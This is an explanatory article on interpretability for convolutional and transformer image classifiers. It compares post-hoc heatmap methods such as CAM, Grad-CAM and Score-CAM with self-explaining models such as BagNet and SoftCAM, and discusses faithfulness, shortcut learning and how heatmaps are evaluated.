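# Post-hoc class activation maps and self-explaining image classifiers: which heatmaps are faithful, and can an explanation be the computation itself?

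## How an image classifier reaches a score, and what a heatmap claims to show

A class activation map is a heatmap whose bright colours mark the parts of a picture that supposedly led an image classifier to its answer. If a network labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia", for example, a radiologist has reason to ask where in the lungs the evidence lies before acting on the label. Some researchers take a finished network and compute a map from it afterwards. Others build a network that first computes a map of evidence and then averages that map to get its answer. Researchers disagree about which approach gives the truer account of a network, and the answer depends on a few details of how a network gets from pixels to a score.

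### From pixels to a coarse grid

Most of this work concerns convolutional neural networks, long the standard tool of computer vision, though transformers have replaced them for some purposes. Suppose ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, receives a colour photograph of a train, 512 by 512 pixels. The photograph enters as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer slides a filter, a block of weights that covers 7 by 7 pixels, across the photograph. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the photograph matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain slant. Together the sums form a feature map, which is the grid of numbers that one channel of a convolutional layer produces for an image. The first layer has 64 filters, so it has 64 channels and produces 64 feature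 maps. Each later layer runs its own filters over the feature maps of the layer before, so channels deep in the network can respond to wheels or stretches of rail. Training, rather than a human designer, sets the weights that determine these patterns.

The grids shrink as the image passes through the network, which saves computation and widens the area that later filters cover. The first layer moves its filters two pixels at a time, which halves each side of the grid. A pooling layer then keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood, again in steps of two. The network's code, printed in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), contains three more such halvings. Together the five halvings reduce each side from 512 to 256, 128, 64, 32 and finally 16, so the network ends with 2,048 feature maps of 16 by 16 cells each. The older VGG-16 network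 also ends with a 16 by 16 grid (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025, *Soft-CAM*). An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size in work on the ImageNet photograph collection, leaves a smaller grid of 7 by 7 cells.

Each cell of the 16 by 16 grid sits over a block of 32 by 32 pixels, but a much larger part of the image can affect its value. The part of the image that can affect a cell is called its receptive field. For a cell in ResNet-50's first layer, this is a square of 7 by 7 pixels. The pooling step that follows combines 3 by 3 neighbouring cells, spaced two pixels apart, so the receptive field grows to 11 by 11. Every later layer that combines neighbours enlarges it again. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that it is very large by the last layer.

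### From the grid to a probability

The layers up to this point are the backbone of the network. The head is what remains: the last layers, which turn the feature maps into class scores. ResNet-50 has a short head. Global average pooling replaces each feature map by its mean over all positions, so that 2,048 grids of 256 cells become 2,048 single numbers. A linear layer then multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results, with a separate set of weights for every class. The total is the class's logit, its raw score before the scores become probabilities. With Aₖ for the k-th feature map, w(k, c) for the weight that links it to class c, and b(c) for a constant:

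logit(c) = b(c) + Σₖ w(k, c) × mean(Aₖ)

A pooled linear head consists of global average pooling followed by one linear layer. DenseNet also has one, but VGG-16's head has several layers with non-linear steps between them, so no single weight links a feature map to a class.

The last operation, softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all classes. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 for "train", "boat" and "car" become probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The probability of "train" can therefore fall just because the logit of "boat" has risen. Mucsányi and colleagues write that heatmap methods usually explain the logit. A pooled linear head computes the logit only by averaging, weighting and adding, and people have good intuitions about how much each item contributes to a sum.

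Pooling discards position. A feature map with the value 256 in one cell and zero in the other 255 has a mean of 1, and so does a feature map with 1 in every cell. The linear layer receives the same number in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a strong response in one corner from a faint one everywhere.

To show where the evidence was, both sides of the dispute must go back to the grid as it was before pooling. A class activation map is a weighted sum of feature maps for one class, and the methods differ mainly in where they get the weights. An evidence map is a grid of scores for one class from which the network computes that class's logit, usually by averaging. For the train photograph, either map has 16 by 16 cells, and software must enlarge it 32 times in each direction to cover the picture, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels. Interpolation between neighbouring cells gives the heatmap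 smooth contours, which can make it look more precise than the grid was. Mucsányi and colleagues call the step from grid cell to pixels a "huge leap of trust" and find no theoretical justification for the enlargement, although they add that the maps do fairly well in tests.

### Explaining afterwards, or predicting from the explanation

Post-hoc methods, such as CAM, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, compute an explanation from a trained model, and that explanation plays no part in the model's prediction. Self-explaining classifiers, such as BagNet and SoftCAM, compute their prediction from the same map that serves as the explanation.

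Supporters of self-explaining classifiers argue that a post-hoc method only approximates what the network did and may mark regions that did not affect the answer. They say self-explaining classifiers avoid this risk by computing the answer from the map. Supporters of post-hoc maps reply that their methods explain the networks people already use, and that a map is not necessarily a good explanation just because the classifier uses it to compute the answer.

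Djoumessi and Berens consider post-hoc maps too unreliable for clinical use in medical imaging. They also concede that earlier self-explaining models needed special architectures and did not carry over to standard networks, a limitation that SoftCAM is meant to fix. In research on language, Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) discusses the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that inherently interpretable, or self-explaining, models give more faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg answer that a claim of inherent interpretability must itself be checked. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that weights some words more than others as part of the computation. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

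### The train and the tracks

A heatmap can be good in several ways. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many papers conflate the two or don't make clear which they mean. Image research also measures localisation, which is how well a heatmap overlaps a region that people have marked as relevant.

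Suppose a network has learned to recognise trains by the tracks. Most photographs of trains also show tracks, so the network gets most of its training pictures right, and ordinary training does nothing to correct it. A faithful heatmap for this network marks the tracks. It looks wrong to a person, who would mark the locomotive and carriages, and it scores badly on localisation. A map that crisply outlined the train would look right and score well, but it would misrepresent how the network recognises trains.

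*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes a winning entry in PASCAL VOC, a photograph-labelling competition, that recognised trains by the rails, boats by the water and horses by a copyright watermark found on many of the horse pictures. Organisers and entrants had overlooked the watermark for years. The classifier was a Fisher Vector model, an older technique, and not a convolutional network. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), a study behind this account, compared it with a neural network. Without the watermark, the bright spot in the Fisher Vector model's heatmap disappeared, but the neural network's prediction and heatmap did not change. Heatmaps can therefore expose a shortcut, but finding it in one model is no evidence that another model shares it.

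With convolutional networks, the tracks do appear in the maps. *Railroad is not a Train* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) measured how often by turning class activation maps into masks and comparing them with pixel-by-pixel labels of whole scenes. For every 100 train pixels that the maps marked correctly, they also marked 11 pixels of railroad as train. For boats, they marked 74 pixels of water for every 100 of boat. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization* (2025) describes the same problem with smoke and chimneys, which appear together so often that a classifier struggles to locate the smoke.

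Lee and colleagues count the spill as error, and for their purpose it is one. They wanted masks from which to train a program that traces the outlines of objects, and a mask of a train should not include the railroad. But they did not test whether the classifier had used the tracks. If it had, the pixels on the railroad were the part of the map that a doubtful user most needed to see, and wiping them off the map alone would have improved the mask and spoiled the explanation. (Their own remedy retrains the classifier, so the network changes along with the map.)

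The usual localisation score has the same weakness. To test CAM, its inventors kept the cells above 20 per cent of the map's maximum and drew the tightest box around the largest connected patch. They counted a success if the area this box shared with a human-drawn box was at least half the area the two covered together. Mucsányi and colleagues object that this comparison uses the image and the correct label but not the model. A procedure that outlined the train in every photograph would get a perfect score whether the network used the train or the tracks.

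Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people also cannot tell by inspection whether a map is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the map. They imagine a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the program's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case, because it invites unwarranted trust.

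To find out whether a network uses the tracks, someone has to change the picture and see how the score changes. If the logit for "train" stays high for a photograph of empty track, the rails are enough to produce a high score. The more common method is the deletion test, which masks the regions a map ranks highest and measures how far the model's score falls. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that a heatmap is a claim about which parts of the input mattered, which one can test by erasing those parts. They caution that such tests assume that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, so they want a graded measure of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no verdict. No such measure has been settled on yet. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis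 that also distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

### Where the two sides part

Some of the dispute may have no basis, because the two kinds of map may not differ. On a network with a pooled linear head, both combine the same feature maps using one weight per channel. Where the maps do differ, critics say that post-hoc methods mark regions the network never used, a claim that needs evidence for each method separately. The grid is also disputed. Self-explaining classifiers built on standard backbones have the same coarse grid and wide receptive fields as post-hoc maps, so for both kinds it is uncertain whether a cell represents the patch of image beneath it. Tests of faithfulness ought to decide between the maps, but how much they decide depends on what each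 test measures. It is also uncertain whether a map explains the computation just by being the computation. A network could average its evidence map into the logit for "train", with the highest scores in the cells over the rails, and a person could read every number in that map without learning what in those cells had raised the score.

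## The case for post-hoc maps: CAM, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM

Supporters of post-hoc maps argue that an explanation should leave the network unchanged. A hospital that wants to explain its image classifier has usually already chosen a network for its accuracy, and may have spent months checking it. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, accept that simple rule-based systems are easier to follow than deep networks but usually less accurate. Their method computes a heatmap from the existing deep network without changing its predictions, so getting an explanation doesn't require giving up accuracy.

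The method also works on many kinds of network, because it needs only a score that depends smoothly on the feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to classifiers and to networks that write captions for pictures or answer questions about them. Someone who distrusts another team's network can also use the method to examine it if they have a copy.

Their best example is a map that led to a better model. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82 per cent accuracy on the final test. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was mistaking female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. The researchers retrained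 the network with more female doctors and male nurses in a training set of the same size, and accuracy rose to 90 per cent. Counting the men and women would have revealed the imbalance without a heatmap, but would not have shown whether the network relied on it. The gain after retraining suggests that it did.

They also asked 54 crowd workers to compare VGG-16 with the less accurate AlexNet on pictures that both had classified correctly. The workers saw only the shared answer and a heatmap from each network, then rated how reliable the networks seemed relative to each other on a scale from −2 to 2. The average rating was 1.27 in favour of VGG-16. The maps therefore gave the workers some information about quality that the answers did not, but tidier-looking maps for VGG-16 would have had the same effect even if they were unfaithful.

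### CAM: using the weights of the last layer

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the class activation map. A pooled linear head averages each feature map and then multiplies the averages by the weights for the class. Zhou and colleagues pointed out that one can swap these two operations without changing the total. Weighting first gives a grid:

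map(i, j) = Σₖ w(k, c) × Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j. To compute each of the 256 cells in ResNet-50's "train" map, CAM multiplies the cell's 2,048 values by their weights for "train" and adds the results. The mean of the grid plus the constant b(c) is the logit, so on such a network CAM gives the same grid as a built-in evidence map.

CAM requires almost no extra computation. The network already computes every feature map when it classifies an image, so a single forward pass (one run of the image through the network) is enough to produce the maps for all classes. In Zhou and colleagues' example of a domed building, the "dome" map covers the round upper part and the "palace" map covers the flat part below.

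CAM has the drawback of needing a pooled linear head. To use it on AlexNet and VGG, Zhou and colleagues replaced the last layers with a new convolutional layer and a pooled linear head, then trained the networks further on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures. They also rebuilt GoogLeNet to get a grid of 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. They report that these changes reduced accuracy by 1 to 2 per cent in most cases. That fits the looser measure, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. The loss was larger on the single best guess. VGG's error rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent and GoogLeNet's from 31.9 to 35.0. AlexNet's rose from 42.6 to 51.1, and adding two layers brought it down to 44.9.

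Anyone who rebuilds a network this way also ends up explaining a different network from the original. This is a serious objection for a hospital that already uses a VGG classifier, but it doesn't apply to one that uses ResNet or DenseNet, since those are built with the right kind of head.

### Grad-CAM: gradients in place of weights

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a similar map from any convolutional network, including VGG-16, whose head has no single weight for each feature map. They used a gradient instead, the rate at which the logit would change if the value in one cell rose slightly. Software computes gradients in a backward pass from the logit back through the layers. For Grad-CAM, the pass can stop at the last convolutional layer, so it covers only the head.

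This gives one gradient for every cell of every feature map. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the Z cells of each feature map and uses the average as that map's weight:

α(k, c) = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂logit(c) / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets every negative cell to zero, a step that engineers call a ReLU:

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ α(k, c) × Aₖ(i, j))

With a pooled linear head, the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map and proportional to w(k, c). Grad-CAM then gives CAM's map with the negative cells set to zero, so Selvaraju and colleagues call their method a generalisation of CAM.

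The Grad-CAM paper compared Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG-16 with CAM on the rebuilt version. The unmodified network had the lower classification error, 30.38 against 33.40 per cent. Localisation errors were similar. Grad-CAM's was lower when only the network's best guess counted (56.51 against 57.20 per cent), but CAM's was lower when the five best guesses counted (45.14 against 46.41 per cent). This benchmark accepts a box only if the network also names the object correctly, so Grad-CAM's small lead on the best guess may come from the more accurate network rather than a better map. Supporters of post-hoc methods would still prefer Grad-CAM, because it lets them keep the more accurate network.

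### Score-CAM: trying out each feature map

In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave up gradients for two reasons. The first was saturation. Suppose a unit in VGG-16's head reaches full strength as soon as it receives a signal for either wheels or rails. In a photograph with both, slightly weakening the wheel signal changes nothing, so the gradient for the wheels is close to zero, even though the wheels alone would have fully activated the unit. The second was what they called false confidence. Grad-CAM can give a large weight to a feature map even when the region it marks adds little to the score. When they masked a picture with one feature map at a time, the map with the largest weight did not raise the score the most.

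Score-CAM measures the effect of each feature map directly. It enlarges the feature map to the size of the image and rescales its values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It multiplies the image by this mask, which leaves the pixels under high values visible and darkens the rest. The network then scores the masked image X ∘ Hₖ, and Score-CAM subtracts the score of a baseline image X₀, such as a black one:

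s(k, c) = logit(c) for X ∘ Hₖ − logit(c) for X₀

A softmax across the channels turns these differences into weights:

α(k, c) = exp(s(k, c)) / Σₘ exp(s(m, c))

The last step is the same as in Grad-CAM, a weighted sum of the feature maps followed by a ReLU.

The price is one forward pass for every channel. For ResNet-50 the three methods compare as follows.

| Method | Networks it suits | Computation for one class | For each further class |
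|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | Only those with a pooled linear head | 1 forward pass | Another weighted sum |
| Grad-CAM | Any convolutional network | 1 forward pass and 1 partial backward pass | 1 partial backward pass |
| Score-CAM | Any convolutional network | 1 forward pass, then 2,048 more on masked images | Another weighted sum |

*Fusion-CAM* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM took an average of 0.028 seconds per ImageNet image and Score-CAM took 4.036 seconds. At those rates, processing the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would take 23 minutes with Grad-CAM and 56 hours with Score-CAM. The difference hardly matters to a doctor with one X-ray, but it matters a lot to someone checking a whole dataset for shortcuts. Much of the later work on gradient-free maps tries to reduce the number of forward passes. *Cluster-CAM* (2023), for example, groups similar feature maps before scoring them.

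How much Score-CAM helps with gradient saturation depends on the classifier head. Jung and Oh (2021) note in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* that everything after the last convolutional layer is linear in the ResNet family, so the gradient of the logit at that layer is a fixed weight and cannot saturate. Saturation is a problem for VGG, for maps taken from earlier layers, and for gradients of the probability instead of the logit.

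The evidence for false confidence is also open to question. With a pooled linear head, feature map k adds exactly w(k, c) × mean(Aₖ) to the logit for class c. Masking the image instead measures how well the network recognises the class from the area where channel k is active, with all 2,048 channels responding to whatever remains visible. The two values can therefore differ even when both are correct.

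### The steps that are choices

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, criticizes these methods for relying heavily on heuristics, and Jung and Oh make a similar criticism of how most of them choose their weights. CAM's weighted sum follows from the network's own arithmetic, but several steps in Grad-CAM and Score-CAM are design choices that could reasonably have been made differently.

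Averaging the gradients is one such choice. For example, a VGG-16 channel might respond to round shapes in a picture with wheels at the bottom and a station clock at the top. A stronger response at the wheels might raise the "train" logit, with a gradient of +2, while a stronger response at the clock might lower it, with a gradient of −2. If the gradients elsewhere are near zero, the average is near zero too, and the channel contributes almost nothing to the map even though the logit depends on it in both places.

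Cai analyses this step with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint payoff among players according to what each adds on average. Here the players are the cells of the grid and the payoff is the network's score. To a first approximation, a cell's share is the sum over channels of its own gradient times its own value, which is the formula used by a variant called HiResCAM. Grad-CAM replaces the cell's own gradient with the average, so its result differs from that share unless all the gradients in a feature map are equal. Cai defends averaging on the grounds that single gradients can be noisy, while the feature maps are more dependable.

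Selvaraju and colleagues also chose to drop negative values with a ReLU, because these probably belong to other objects in the picture and they want the map to show only evidence for the class. Take a grid of four cells with the values 8, 4, −6 and −2, which add up to 4. After the ReLU, the map shows 8, 4, 0 and 0. A picture whose cells were 8, 4, 0 and 0 before the ReLU would have the same map, even though its total is three times as large.

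They tested these choices by localisation error. Removing the ReLU raised the error from Grad-CAM's 59.65 per cent to 74.98. Taking the largest gradient in each feature map instead of the average gave 59.96, almost the same as Grad-CAM. Ignoring the signs of the gradients gave 58.19, which was better than Grad-CAM. They kept the signs anyway, because the maps looked slightly worse without them and the benchmark hardly tests whether a map can distinguish two classes. This reasoning is sensible if the aim is to find objects, but it is weak support for faithfulness, which localisation does not measure.

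Score-CAM's softmax cancels out the baseline score, which is the same for every channel, so the weights would be identical without it. The softmax also makes the weights grow exponentially with the logits, so three channels whose masked images have logits of 10, 9 and 3 get weights of about 73, 27 and 0.07 per cent. No weight can be negative, so although a channel that responds to water may lower the logit for "train" considerably, Score-CAM still adds its feature map to the "train" heatmap, if only faintly. ResNet-50's last feature maps contain no negative values either, so the final ReLU changes nothing.

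Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 discards the strength of a response. As a Score-CAM mask, a feature map that peaks at 0.1 is as bright as one that peaks at 10. Heatmap software usually rescales the finished map as well, whichever method produced it. Selvaraju and colleagues have a striking example, although they use it to make a different point. They altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so slightly that a person would not notice, until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and gave "boxer" and "tiger cat" practically none. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still picked out the two animals. The researchers count this as robustness. But it also means that a class the network has all but ruled out can have a map as vivid as the winner's. (Softmax may be part of the reason, since the logits for the animals could have stayed high while the one for "airliner" rose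 far above them.)

In CAM and Grad-CAM, enlarging the grid affects only the final heatmap. Score-CAM first enlarges each feature map and uses it to select which pixels reach the network, so the interpolation method also affects the weights.

### An early test against occlusion

A heuristic step may still produce a faithful map, but only a test can show that it does. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, observed that researchers mostly judged heatmaps by human opinion or by localisation. Selvaraju and colleagues had made an early attempt to do better. They made an occlusion map by covering patches of a picture one at a time and recording how much the class score changed. They then measured the rank correlation between this map and each heatmap. The correlation is 1 if both maps rank the locations in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

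Grad-CAM averaged 0.254 and CAM 0.208 over 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007. Guided Backpropagation, an older method that follows gradients back to single pixels, averaged 0.168. Multiplying its map by Grad-CAM's gave the best result, 0.261. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than every existing method, but said that a completely faithful explanation would be the entire model.

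All of these values are low. On a single picture, a rank correlation of 0.25 would account for roughly 6 per cent of the variation in the ranking. The values may be low partly because the occlusion maps change with the size of the patch. Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide for their printed maps and chose 35 on appearance, because the result looked both fairly sharp and smooth.

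The gap between Grad-CAM and CAM is hard to interpret too. On a network with a pooled linear head, the two maps differ only in the ReLU, so the gap probably reflects the rebuilt network that CAM required as much as the method itself. The test is historically interesting as an early attempt to check heatmaps against the model rather than a human-drawn box. It ranks a handful of methods from 2016 on networks of that period, but it is poor evidence that any of them was faithful in absolute terms.

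### Many variants, and several different questions

Many variants have followed. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that introduce, refine or analyse class activation maps. Grad-CAM++ weights positive gradients cell by cell, so its map covers several dogs in one picture, or a whole snake, where Grad-CAM tends to highlight only a part. LayerCAM multiplies each cell by its own positive gradient, which makes it usable on earlier layers with finer grids.

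Eshghi and colleagues argue that these methods explain different things rather than forming a ranking from worst to best. Grad-CAM shows how small changes in the feature maps affect a score. Score-CAM shows how much of the score remains when only part of the picture is visible. Finer-CAM explains the difference between two logits, so for a photograph of a sparrow it highlights what distinguishes that species from a similar one and ignores the beak and wings that both have. Two maps of the same picture can therefore differ and both be correct. A user who wants to know why the network answered "train" rather than "tram" needs a different map from one who wants to know what supports "train".

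Eshghi and colleagues also find that newer methods do not reliably beat older ones, and that papers are hard to compare because they use different layers, thresholds and tests. They still regard Grad-CAM and its close relatives as the fastest and most convenient tools for a first look. Some recent methods create another problem by adding a second model. If a researcher sharpens a map with SAM, a general-purpose program for outlining objects, the crisp edges come partly from SAM, and the classifier may never have used them.

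The methods are also getting more complicated. Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026) introduced ADAPT-CAM in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*. It combines first- and second-order gradients, adjusts local contrast, reduces the influence of weaker channels and smooths the result. It sets its main parameters separately for each image, and on two image datasets it matched or beat established methods on several measures. Sahar and colleagues justify the contrast step partly by analogy with the way animals' visual systems compare a spot with its surroundings. That step may well produce clearer maps, but a classifier need not work the way animal vision does.

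The name "Grad-CAM" does not always refer to the same algorithm. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) reports that some software called Grad-CAM averages only the positive gradients rather than all of them.

The confusion is worse with vision transformers, which have no obvious counterpart to a feature map. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, turns each into a list of numbers called a token, and lets the tokens exchange information through attention. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places in a single transformer block where a researcher could take the numbers for a heatmap, and each gives the heatmap a different mathematical meaning. Many vision transformers also classify from one special token that belongs to no patch. In those networks the patch tokens that leave the last block no longer affect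 the logit, so their gradients are zero, and a researcher has to take the numbers from an earlier point. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a close relative on vision transformers and found that most did not fully explain how they had adapted it.

CAM itself is easier to apply here. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that some vision transformers average their patch tokens and pass the result to a linear layer, which is effectively a pooled linear head. Zhou and colleagues' formula therefore works on these models with tokens in place of grid cells, without retraining the network or computing a gradient.

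## The case for classifiers that predict from an evidence map

Suppose a doctor gets a heatmap for "pneumonia" that is brightest over the patient's collarbone. Either the network relies on the collarbone or the heatmap is wrong, and the doctor can't tell which. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a post-hoc explanation may be little help in repairing a flawed model because its user must "troubleshoot two models rather than one". If the network had computed its answer from the map, the doctor would at least know that the bright cells had raised the score.

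Rudin mainly has in mind explanations that are themselves models, such as a simple formula fitted to imitate a complicated model. Grad-CAM isn't a second model in that sense, because it makes no predictions. But its own steps, such as averaging gradients and dropping negative values, can introduce errors even when the network is working properly. Rudin's point about error rates therefore applies to Grad-CAM too. If an explanation method is right 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and a user who can't tell which explanations are wrong has reason to doubt all of them.

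Rudin's best-developed example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It needs more than 130 inputs, so if people mistype 1 per cent of the entries, more than half of the forms contain an error. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and earlier offences is about as accurate as COMPAS, and a judge can read all of it.

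A medical example gives less support to built-in explanations. Researchers noticed that an X-ray network was responding to the word "portable", which was printed on some images and identified the type of machine. Rudin writes that an interpretable model would have exposed the problem, but that a black box with an explanation would have too.

Rudin suggests a rule for certain high-stakes decisions: nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more computation and subject knowledge, and that many organisations have no one trained to build them, whereas most post-hoc methods need little more than a gradient. Rudin replies that in high-stakes work this effort is a smaller burden than a flawed model.

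The rule depends on the interpretable model being as accurate as the black box. This is easy to check for a model made up of three rules about age and earlier offences. To check it for photographs, someone first has to build a network that predicts from its own explanation, and several groups have done so in quite different ways.

### BagNet: one small patch at a time

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, borrowed an idea from software that sorts documents. A bag-of-words program counts how often each word occurs and ignores the order. Before deep learning, many of the best image classifiers similarly counted small visual patterns and ignored where they were in the picture.

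BagNet keeps the counting but uses a deep network to recognise the patterns. The version called BagNet-33 considers one square of 33 by 33 pixels at a time. Its convolutional layers turn the square into 2,048 numbers, and a linear layer turns those into a score for every class. The scores of all the squares, laid out in their places, form one evidence map per class. BagNet averages each map to get the logit, then applies softmax. With p running over the P patches:

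logit(c) = (1/P) × Σₚ score(p, c)

BagNet-17 and BagNet-9 do the same with squares of 17 and 9 pixels.

To limit the network to small patches without cutting up the picture, Brendel and Bethge replaced most of ResNet-50's 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which combine the channels within a cell but ignore the neighbouring cells. The receptive field therefore stops growing at 33 pixels. They criticise CAM because its feature maps draw on the whole image, which leaves it unclear how the heatmap relates to the pixels underneath.

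Since nothing outside a patch can affect its score, a researcher can sort every patch in a dataset by score and examine the highest-scoring ones. Brendel and Bethge did this with ImageNet's validation pictures. BagNet often recognised the tench, a fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people in those photographs tend to hold the fish up. It recognised book jackets by the text on them, so it mistook T-shirts and websites with lettering for book jackets. It identified grooms mainly by the place where the suit meets the neck, which many other kinds of picture also contain. Both BagNet-33 and VGG-16 classified one photograph of a cleaver as "Granny Smith", and the highest-scoring patches showed the apple-like edges of sliced cucumber.

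These are shortcuts of the same kind as the train tracks, and they were found without any post-hoc method. The sorted patches are more specific than a coarse heatmap, which would have shown that the region around the fish mattered but not that the fingers alone were enough.

BagNet adds up its evidence without checking how the parts fit together, so a picture of five unconnected wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. The exact size of each score matters less than the colours of a heatmap suggest. When Brendel and Bethge replaced every score with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 if it was below, accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 per cent at the best thresholds, so BagNet is largely counting the patches that look enough like the class.

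Brendel and Bethge define interpretability narrowly, as how a model combines evidence from small patches into a decision about the whole image. A deep network still computes each patch's score, and they don't claim to explain that part.

BagNet is slower than ResNet-50. It processed about 155 images a second at 224 by 224 pixels, against 570 for ResNet-50, because it shrinks its grids less and so has many more cells to compute in later layers. But BagNet produces evidence maps for all classes along with its prediction, whereas Score-CAM would need 2,048 further passes through ResNet-50 to produce its first map.

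### A penalty on the map: the sparse BagNet

An evidence map can be exact and still be hard to read. If hundreds of patches have small positive and negative scores, the scores may largely cancel out in the average, and a doctor looking at the map sees speckle. In 2023 Djoumessi, Berens and several colleagues changed BagNet to deal with this. *Self-Explainable Machine Learning for Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a doctoral thesis that Berens supervised, describes how they replaced the old classification layer with a convolutional layer, so that the network produces the evidence maps explicitly, and then added a lasso penalty on those maps. The penalty grows with the absolute size of every score, so training pushes a patch's score toward zero unless it improves the prediction.

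The thesis reports a retrospective clinical study in which the sparse BagNet's explanations improved ophthalmologists' diagnostic accuracy by 17 per cent and cut their decision time by about 25 per cent. Few heatmap methods have comparable evidence that they help their intended users. However, the study measured whether the explanations were useful, and a map can be useful without being faithful.

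### SoftCAM: a new head on a standard network

BagNet needs its own backbone. Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *SoftCAM*, leave the backbone of a standard network alone and change only the head. Where an ordinary ResNet-50 would average its feature maps, SoftCAM applies a 1 by 1 convolution, which computes the same kind of weighted sum in each cell as CAM and adds the constant b(c). The result is the evidence map E(c):

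E(c)(i, j) = b(c) + Σₖ w(k, c) × Aₖ(i, j)

A network that distinguishes healthy from diseased retinas has two such maps. SoftCAM averages each one and applies softmax to the two averages. In the notation of Djoumessi and Berens, where g is the backbone and h is the new head, the prediction for an image X is:

ŷ = Softmax(AvgPool(h(g(X))))

For VGG-16, which has several layers in its head, Djoumessi and Berens turn each of those layers into a 1 by 1 convolution. The new network applies the non-linear steps between these layers to each cell separately, before averaging, so it computes a different function from the original. In both cases the conversion requires training. Djoumessi and Berens started from ImageNet weights and trained each network on medical images for 70 epochs, or passes through the training data. A hospital that adapts a general-purpose network to its own X-rays has to do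 similar training anyway.

The maps exist during training, so the training process can shape them. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has three parts:

loss = CE(y, ŷ) + λ₁ × Σ |E(c)(i, j)| + λ₂ × Σ E(c)(i, j)²

CE is cross-entropy, the standard charge for giving the correct class a low probability. The second term is the lasso and the third is known as a ridge penalty. The sums run over all cells and classes, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts. (Djoumessi and Berens print the ridge term without the square. For a single cell that would make it identical to the lasso, so they presumably mean the usual squared form.)

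The earlier grid of four cells, with the values 8, 4, −6 and −2 and a total of 4, also shows how the two penalties differ. The lasso penalty for this map is 20, the sum of the absolute values. A map with 4, 0, 0 and 0 has the same total, and therefore gives the same logit, but its penalty is only 4. The lasso thus discourages evidence that cancels other evidence, and it pushes cells that contribute little all the way to zero. It doesn't favor concentrating the remaining evidence in one cell over spreading it across several, since the penalty for 1, 1, 1 and 1 is also 4.

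The ridge penalty is 120 for the original map, 16 for the map with a single 4, and only 4 for the map with four 1s. It penalizes large peaks heavily and small values very little, so the evidence spreads out and few cells reach exactly zero.

Djoumessi and Berens recommend the lasso for small lesions, where a doctor wants few false alarms, and the ridge for diseases such as pneumonia that can fill a large part of a lung. On chest X-rays, lasso maps had more of their evidence inside the boxes clinicians drew, while ridge maps covered more of the boxes.

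The penalty in SoftCAM changes the network itself, so the zeros on its map contribute nothing to the average. Blanking out the fainter cells of a Grad-CAM heatmap would also make it sparse, but the network would still have used those cells. Readers should nevertheless be cautious about tidy SoftCAM maps, because they describe a network trained to produce tidy maps, and a version without the penalty might rely on wider areas of the image.

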